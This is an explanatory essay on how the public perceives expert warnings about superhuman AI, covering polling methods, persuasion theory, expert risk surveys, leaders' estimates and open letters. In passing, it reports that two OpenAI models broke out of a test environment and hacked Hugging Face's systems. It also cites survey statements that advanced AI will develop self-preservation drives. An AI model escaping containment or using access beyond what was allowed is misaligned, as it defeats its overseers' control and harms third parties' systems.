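# What the public knows of expert views on superhuman AI, and how leaders' statements shape opinion

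## Terms, and how leaders' words can change opinion

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. For years, some of the researchers and executives who build these machines have warned that AI may come to surpass people at nearly all such work, and that this could kill everyone. A few have added that people should merge with the machines to keep up. Because these speakers build AI, one might expect their claims to have changed what most people think. Does the public hear these claims, believe them and act on them?

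Much of the confusion on this subject comes from how terms are defined. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Pollsters define it in different ways, and a respondent who expects a machine smarter than any one person may not expect one smarter than all of humanity combined.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Researchers half-jokingly call their personal estimates of this risk, or of the risk of similar catastrophes, p(doom). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports two such estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade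 above 10%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Hinton's includes catastrophes short of extinction and has no time limit.

Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer, which nobody has done. Human-machine merger is a looser term for joining people and AI, for example through brain implants, so that people keep pace with machines. Someone can welcome an implant and still find uploading absurd, so a poll about one is a poor guide to opinion on the other.

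### Five things that polls measure

A headline such as "Most people fear AI" can rest on any of five quantities. The questions below are invented.

| Quantity | A question that gets at it | What a high figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: whether a person has heard of a claim | "What, if anything, have you heard scientists say about where AI is heading?" | Whether the person thinks the claim is true |
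| Belief: whether a person thinks it true or likely | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century?" | Whether the person had ever considered it before the interview |
| Worry: how much it troubles a person | "How often do you worry about that?" | Whether the person wants any law about it |
| Policy preference: what a person wants done | "Should governments forbid superhuman AI until scientists can show that it is safe?" | Whether the person would change a vote over it |
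| Salience: how high it ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on | "What is the most important problem facing the country?" | Which remedy the person favours |

These are separate things, not points on one scale from ignorance to alarm. The best-documented example is the fear of nuclear war. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of what adults, mostly Americans, thought about nuclear war. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but hardly any of them wrote a letter, signed a petition or joined a group.

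So a pollster could accurately have described the same public as pessimistic, calm, firmly in favour of arms control or inactive. Fiske finds the inaction less odd than it looks, because most people do little in politics beyond voting, and there was no sign that people expected their own efforts to make a difference. Human extinction caused by AI is also hypothetical, total and beyond any one person's control. The comparison fails in one respect, because the public had clearly heard of nuclear weapons, which had already destroyed two cities, but may not have heard of superhuman AI.

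### Prompted and unprompted questions

A prompted question names the risk and asks for a view, while an unprompted one leaves the respondent to raise it. Suppose a pollster has two similar samples of 1,000 people. The pollster asks the first sample, "What worries you most about AI, if anything?" and 40 people mention human extinction. The pollster asks the second, "Some scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction. How worried are you about this?" and 550 people say they are very or somewhat worried.

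The share of people who fear extinction is 4% when the question is unprompted and 55% when it is prompted, and neither figure is wrong. The unprompted figure includes only people who think of extinction first, so it misses anyone who has heard the warning and takes it seriously but worries more about losing a job. The prompted figure includes those people, but it also includes people who first met the idea in the question itself, which attributes it to "some scientists". The 55% therefore cannot serve as a measure of awareness.

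Real gaps are wide too, like the invented one. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% chose the economy when it was on a list of five options, and 35% named it when there was no list. Only 8% of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who didn't hear it. If a prompted question about extinction comes early in the interview, more people will also mention extinction when answering a later open question. To avoid this kind of effect, Pew generally puts its open questions near the start.

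Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that wording has so much power because most people have no ready-made opinion at the level of detail a survey demands. They have a jumble of partly conflicting thoughts, and they answer from whichever are at the top of their heads. In one Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. When interviewers asked the same people the same two questions six months apart, only about half gave the same answer both times.

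Polling is still useful despite this, but each form of question suits a different purpose. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested open-ended questions experimentally and found that the answers do, on balance, reflect what concerns people. Open-ended questions are thus better for measuring awareness and salience. For policy preferences, pollsters can hardly avoid prompting, since few respondents will describe a licensing scheme for AI laboratories without being asked about one.

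### Hearing a message and accepting it

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the best-known account of how a remark by a scientist or chief executive can affect poll answers. Political scientists call it the Receive-Accept-Sample model, after its three steps. A person first receives the message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accepts or rejects it. Accepted messages add to the person's "considerations", Zaller's word for reasons to favour one side of an issue. When a pollster asks a question, the person samples a few of these considerations, mostly recent and prominent ones, and bases the answer on them.

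The rates for the first two steps multiply. If 30 of 100 people hear a warning about AI and 40% of those people accept it, 12 change their minds (0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12). Of the other 88, 18 heard the warning and rejected it, and 70 never heard it.

If 30 people hear the warning and 40% of them accept it, 12 change their minds. Doubling the audience to 60 raises that number to 24, while halving the acceptance rate to 20% with the original audience lowers it to 6. Doing both leaves it at 12, so a speaker who doubles the audience in a way that halves their credibility changes no more minds than before.

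The same 12% could also result if everybody heard the warning and 88% dismissed it. A poll only about belief cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because more publicity would help if few people have heard the warning, but would do very little if nearly all have heard it and most were unmoved.

The multiplication omits an important part of Zaller's theory, which is that reach and acceptance are not independent. People who follow public affairs closely hear more messages, but they are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values, and so at resisting it. Suppose people whose leanings run against a warning are sorted by attention (the numbers are again invented). Among the inattentive, 10% hear the warning and 60% of those accept it, or 6 in 100 overall. In the middle group, 50% hear it and 40% of those accept it, or 20 in 100. Among the most attentive,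 90% hear it but only 10% of those accept it, or 9 in 100. Opinion changes most in the middle group, where people are attentive enough to hear the message but not informed enough to argue with it.

"Change their minds" is also too strong a phrase. In the chapter *Basic processes of “attitude change”* (1992), Zaller describes opinion change as a shift in the balance of considerations, not the replacement of one settled view with another. If a person has four favourable thoughts about AI and one unfavourable one, and answers polls from a single thought picked at random, the chance of an unfavourable answer is one in five. If the person then accepts a warning that adds a second unfavourable thought, the chance rises to two in six, or 33%. This person will still sound favourable in most interviews. Since fresh considerations come to mind more easily than old ones, a poll in the week after a famous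 warning should show a bigger shift than a poll three months later.

Warnings about AI usually come alongside company leaders' promises of cures and prosperity, sometimes in the same speech. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing flows of messages, whose effect depends on their relative intensity. By that reasoning, a great deal of talk about AI's dangers may leave average opinion unchanged if talk about its benefits has grown as fast.

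Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the theory on the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free-trade agreement with the United States. The theory's predictions about who receives political messages held up fairly well. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. Its predictions about who accepts those messages did badly, because aware voters were no better than others at matching their opinion to their prior leanings. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that a fierce campaign lets nearly everyone who hears the messages connect them to those leanings. They also object, with some justice, that the theory is too easy to adjust to fit the evidence, since its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and a defender can decide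 both after seeing the result.

For AI, the distinction between hearing a message and accepting it is sound, but the more detailed claims about who resists persuasion deserve less confidence.

### Cues and credibility

Few people can judge for themselves whether a machine might escape control, but they can judge who is speaking. An elite cue is a signal from a leader or expert that people use as a shortcut when forming an opinion ("elite" here means anyone with a public platform and some standing, not the rich). In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) looks back at his book after twenty years and still holds that people who face a confusing number of issues take their positions from the political figures they most trust.

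But Zaller thinks the book overstated how much this influence matters. He relies on work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that American voters adopt the positions of their party's leaders but then give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate. In Zaller's words, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". The public also influences politicians, who choose their cues partly by what they expect the public to want. Zaller adds that some opinions are latent, meaning that they barely register in polls but become powerful when events bring them to the surface. An issue's low salience today is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay low after an accident.

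Applying this to AI is also difficult because Zaller's cues come mostly from party leaders, whom voters already know and trust or distrust. Most of the public has no such familiarity with laboratory scientists, so research on persuasion is a better guide to their influence. Druckman (2021), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, reviews theories in which people with the motivation and ability to think hard about a message weigh its content, while others rely on simple signs, above all whether the speaker seems credible. A technical subject that feels remote should lead many people to rely on such signs. The messenger effect is the difference made by who delivers a message when its content is held fixed.

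A speaker's credibility depends on both knowledge and honesty. An AI executive knows the subject well but has a product to sell, so listeners may doubt the executive's honesty. This is why a statement against the speaker's own interest can persuade more than one that serves it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's AI is dangerous. The listener expects the chief executive to warn the public 15% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe, and otherwise to reassure the public. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a warning raises the listener's estimate to 25%, because it is three times as likely if the AI is dangerous. Reassurance lowers the estimate only to about 9%, because the listener expects it most of the time in either case.

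The whole effect depends on what the listener thinks of the speaker's motives. If the listener thinks executives warn of doom to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that burden smaller rivals, then a warning is just as likely from the maker of a safe product. The ratio is then 1 instead of 3, and the estimate stays at 10%. This is surely the weakness of warnings from people who keep building what they warn about. An employee who resigns in order to speak, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did in September 2026, is harder to dismiss in this way because resigning is a sacrifice. But Druckman notes evidence that people are often averse to those who actively campaign for change, so a speaker who gains credibility by resigning may lose some of it by campaigning.

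A listener may also draw a conclusion that the speaker did not intend. Someone who hears AI developers say "our technology could kill everyone" may easily conclude that the developers are reckless. In Zaller's terms, the listener has received the message but stored a different consideration from the one the speaker offered. Backlash is a turn of opinion or behaviour against AI or its makers, and it can follow messages meant to impress or reassure as well as messages meant to warn.

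### Perceived agreement among experts

Agreement among experts is a stronger cue than one expert's opinion, because people know that a single expert can be a crank. According to *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, people rely on this agreement because it usually points to the right answer and saves them from working through the science.

In the gateway belief model, people who learn what share of experts agree on a claim raise their own estimate of that share. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe the claim and worry about it, which in turn raises their support for action. The model calls perceived agreement the "gateway" because the message affects policy views only by changing that perception.

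van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, set out the model with an experiment on 1,104 Americans. Most of them read some version of the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Across the sample the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. On scales from 0 to 100, worry went from 62.8 to 67.3, and support for public action only from 75.2 to 76.9.

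The rise in support is small because each link in the model passes on only part of the change before it. Van der Linden and colleagues estimate that one extra point of perceived agreement directly adds 0.07 points of worry, and one extra point of worry adds 0.19 points of support. The effects along the other routes are of similar size. Multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results shows that a message that raises perceived agreement by 12.8 points raises support by about half a point. Support was also already high, which left little room for it to rise. The later links are less certain because the experimenters assigned the message at random but could not do the same with worry. The evidence for those links is that people whose worry rose also tended to become more supportive.

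The gateway effect also works in reverse. Studies reviewed in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* found that people lower their estimate of agreement among scientists after reading sceptical material, or news reports that give a few dissenters disproportionate space. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, traced this effect through to lower support for action.

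Researchers have begun to test the model on AI, for example in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). It is harder to use for warnings, because it needs an expert agreement to report. "97% of climate scientists" is a share of a known field, but an open letter with a thousand signatures gives only a count, so readers can't tell whether it represents the view of most AI researchers or a small minority. A truthful report that experts are divided might well lower concern among people who had assumed they agreed.

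### Repetition and the availability cascade

Repetition, which has no special role in the mechanisms so far, may change people's opinions without changing their beliefs. Druckman describes a common way to write an attitude as a weighted sum, ∑vᵢwᵢ, where each vᵢ is a person's rating of the thing on one attribute, each wᵢ is the importance of that attribute, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone rates AI at +6 for usefulness and −8 for danger, and gives usefulness 70% of the weight. Their attitude is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = +1.8. If, after a month of alarming headlines, they give the two attributes equal weight, their attitude becomes 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. They now oppose AI instead of favouring it, though they think it is as useful and as dangerous as before.

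The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe cases where repetition also changes belief. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Usually a striking event sets people talking about a danger. The talk makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, so more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

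Two motives drive a cascade. One is learning, since people who know little about a risk reasonably take their lead from others. Economists have shown how quickly this can produce agreement based on little information. Suppose people in a queue each have a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous, and they announce their verdicts in turn. The first two say "dangerous". The third has a hunch that it is safe but, with two verdicts against one hunch, sensibly says "dangerous" too. Everyone behind is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up agreeing on the strength of two hunches, even though each reasoned sensibly. People with solid information of their own can hold out, and a cascade may stay inside one region, profession or circle of activists.

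The other motive is reputation. People say what seems acceptable to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think, and learn nothing from one another. A cascade of reputation should therefore look stronger on social media and in speeches than in anonymous polls, whereas a cascade of learning should show up in the polls as much as in public.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", whether they work in business, government or campaigning. Much of the article is about harmful cascades, such as the American scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But the definition doesn't require the claims to be false, and they grant that such campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to a neglected problem. Lichtenberg applies the point to AI, arguing that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily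 as a false one, so the size of a warning's audience is not evidence of whether it is true.

That makes cascades hard to detect. A jump in concern after a week of heavy coverage could be a cascade, but it could equally mean that the public heard a sound argument and accepted it. Asking the same question again some months later helps a little, since concern that rests only on what is fresh in memory should fade as coverage does. The result would still be inconclusive, because people also forget good arguments.

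## What AI researchers and company leaders say about superhuman AI

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more work on safety, and many give catastrophe a small but real chance. They disagree widely about how dangerous superhuman AI is and whether to slow its development. The few famous scientists and chief executives whom the public is most likely to hear disagree even more.

### Survey questions about extinction

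In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed nearly everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people (about 15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers. People still quote these answers as the view of "AI researchers", although they are now three years old. Nearly all respondents answered a broad question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received one of three narrower questions, chosen at random.

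| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

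The median is the middle answer, and the means are higher because a minority gave very large figures. On the three narrower questions, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. All of these figures cover both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Headlines usually left out the second possibility and reported a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

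The answers are also inconsistent. Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each question, but the gap in the means is larger than chance would normally produce. Perhaps experts, too, are subject to the availability heuristic, and judge an outcome more likely when a named cause makes it easier to imagine.

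About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster, and the rest chose the current pace. On safety research, 70% thought society should prioritise it more.

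In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers complained that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to the last question in the table, but the other three do not contain that assumption, and their medians are no lower. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions do not specify how AI would kill everyone. But the one question that comes close to doing so drew the highest estimates, so vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the others.

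The critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has come to see AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers take the danger seriously, and mentioned having written an essay on the counterarguments to AI extinction risk.

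That answers the charge of bad faith, but the people who replied may still differ from those who did not. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation, noted that the six venues leave out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that replies come disproportionately from junior people or those keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering $50. They found no large bias where they checked, but people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so a sample with too many of them would overstate the average.

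The worst problem may be that the estimates themselves are unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but even their 5% is better treated as evidence that most of them will not call the risk negligible when asked than as a measurement of the risk.

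### Why about 3% can name extinction when many give it a real probability

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team read and labelled 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%. About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, fewer than named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) or hype (5.1%).

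One person can consistently give both surveys' answers, though they seem to contradict each other, because the London team asked only for the biggest worry, without prompting. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that AI is already spreading false information. That researcher would tell the London team that misinformation is the biggest worry and still answer 5% when AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction.

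The AI Impacts respondents showed the same pattern. When they rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other harm.

People do not worry in proportion to expected deaths, as Fiske's review of attitudes to nuclear war showed. A researcher can therefore see a 5% chance of AI killing eight billion people, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and still worry more about other risks. A researcher may also write "5%" to mean little more than "I can't rule it out".

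Karanam presents the result as a corrective to extinction narratives, and it does correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with doom. But the 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the coders divided the categories. They had separate categories for "alignment and control", the problem of making AI act on human values (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Because some answers had more than one label, these categories and existential risk together cover at most 12% of answers, which is still a small minority. The two surveys also reached different people at different times, which may account for some of the gap between their results.

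### Two ways of picturing AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked for views on nine statements from 111 people with graduate training, published papers or work experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself.

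| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI and beyond is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

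The clusters are opinions that tend to go together, and many people hold some from each. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought the danger was overstated, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. It is sensible to hold both views, but a debate between "doomers" and sceptics tends to obscure that position.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried could also be more likely to read about the subject. Field had respondents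 read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed, which gives the theory little support.

The study had a small sample and a response rate of about 10%. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, about ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. It is believable that safety researchers agree with the claim less than the other groups do, but the size of the gap is uncertain with so few of them.

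### When experts expect it

Experts disagree just as much about dates. Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continues without disruption. A year earlier, the forecast was 2060. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so much of the 69-year gap comes from the wording.

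The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The survey, conducted in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as publicly sold AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This is a lower bar than superhuman AI, which outperforms the best humans.

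The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. News reports tend to leave out that assumption. After accounting for the chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 20% by 2039. Most of the experts also don't expect the world to be unrecognisable by 2040. On average, they gave AI a 35% chance of mattering as much as electricity by then, and an 11% chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans.

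Such forecasts can become outdated within weeks. The median expert on the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

### The estimates that people quote

The public seldom reads expert surveys and is much more likely to come across a famous person's estimate of the risk from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) compares several of these estimates, which ranged from almost zero to near certainty before September 2026.

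| Speaker | Position | Estimate | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Technology executive | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher, formerly at Google | 10% to 20% | AI taking over |
| Yann LeCun | Researcher, founder of AMI Labs | Below 1% | "Doom" |

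LeCun told Axios that any estimate was a wild guess and that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His estimate, as given by Field, is the only one of the five below the 5% median of the AI Impacts survey. Someone who knows expert views only through the other four will therefore think AI researchers are more alarmed than they are.

The last column of the table matters because the same number can be attached to different outcomes. Fortune quotes Hinton as saying there is "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", an estimate Hinton also called a "wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports the same range as the chance that AI causes human extinction, although people could survive a takeover. The outcome also shifted in Amodei's case. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that when the interviewer asked for Amodei's p(doom), Amodei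 objected to the term and gave 25% for an outcome vaguer than extinction. At other times Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophe.

Hinton added that nearly all experts would put the chance of a takeover between 1% and 99%. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates fall outside even that range, if by "doom" they mean such a takeover.

Listeners may also misinterpret a precise-sounding number. Axios points out that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An airline passenger would take the same figure to mean that one flight in ten crashes.

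### Three joint statements

People with different estimates have signed joint statements. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best known on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Meta's leaders did not sign.

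The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 90% could both sign it. The organisers wanted it short. The *Statement* explains that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the aim was to make widely known how many experts shared those concerns. The signatures established that credible people, including some who run AI companies, take the risk seriously, but they could not show what share of researchers agree.

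On 22 October 2025 another campaigning non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, released a statement calling on governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and so did the textbook author Stuart Russell, who called the proposal a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense.

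The coalition was much broader than in 2023. Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice signed, and the total later reached almost 65,000. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as "experts want to ban it", which goes too far, since most of the signers may not be experts. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the institute's lists of prominent signers include none of the three laboratory heads who had signed in 2023. Scientists and executives who had agreed that the risk deserved priority split over asking companies to stop something.

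The third statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the companies. Its signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI's abilities could then advance beyond what anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of such work. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day the statement appeared, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 on 2 August.

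An online copy of the first day's list contains 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Almost a quarter of all signers withheld their names. Named signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

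Unlike with most open letters, we can roughly estimate what share of staff signed this one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% across the three. The staff numbers probably include people in sales and recruitment, so the share of researchers who signed may well be higher. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the letter within a day of its release.

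The signers also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, hoped the laboratories would design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and of slowing down to survive.

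The letter's wording was broad enough for all of them to sign. It never mentions extinction, and thezvi, who supports it, calls the phrase "emerging risks" deliberately ambiguous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. The wording may have attracted more signers, but a member of the public could read the whole letter without learning that some of them fear for everyone's life.

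### Leaders who changed their tone

Altman's public position has changed the most. In a February 2015 blog post, the year OpenAI began, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but said in an interview that November that he no longer expected everyone to go extinct. His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* left out extinction and mentioned only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. In July 2026, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

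Amodei's public statements shifted in a similar way, but less sharply. After signing in 2023, he published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, a long essay on how much good AI could do, written partly to counter his reputation for gloom. He gave the 25% estimate in September 2025. In January 2026 he published another long essay, in which he warned of "real danger" and of power that society might not be ready for, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

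Commercial interest could explain the more optimistic period, when both companies were seeking investors and lawmakers were considering rules. It explains the return to warnings less easily, unless warnings are also good for business. The statements are also consistent with both leaders reacting to events, as the Hugging Face break-in had happened only days before Altman's remark.

Some technology leaders warned that AI might end the human race, but others said there was nothing to fear. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of AGI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

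## Surveys of what the public has heard and knows

To find out whether expert warnings have reached the public, a pollster has to avoid repeating them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports what is probably the best attempt. The Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that works to make such risks better known, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" is too vague to count.

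The Observatory recruits about 300 adults each time through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| Date | Share naming AI | Rise since the previous survey | Rise that luck alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | 10 points | 7.2 points |

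The last column is calculated from the sample sizes. If a share p of a random sample of n people give an answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 34% of 300 people it is 5.4 percentage points, which puts the true figure between 29% and 39%. A comparison of two surveys has to allow for chance variation in both, so the margin for a rise from p₁ to p₂ is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

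The two most recent rises are larger than chance would normally produce, and the rise from 7% to 34% is far larger. The rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be due to chance. The first rise is borderline because the Observatory rounds its figures. If 22 people named AI in the first survey and 35 in the second, the percentages would round to 7% and 12%, but the difference would be only 4.3 points.

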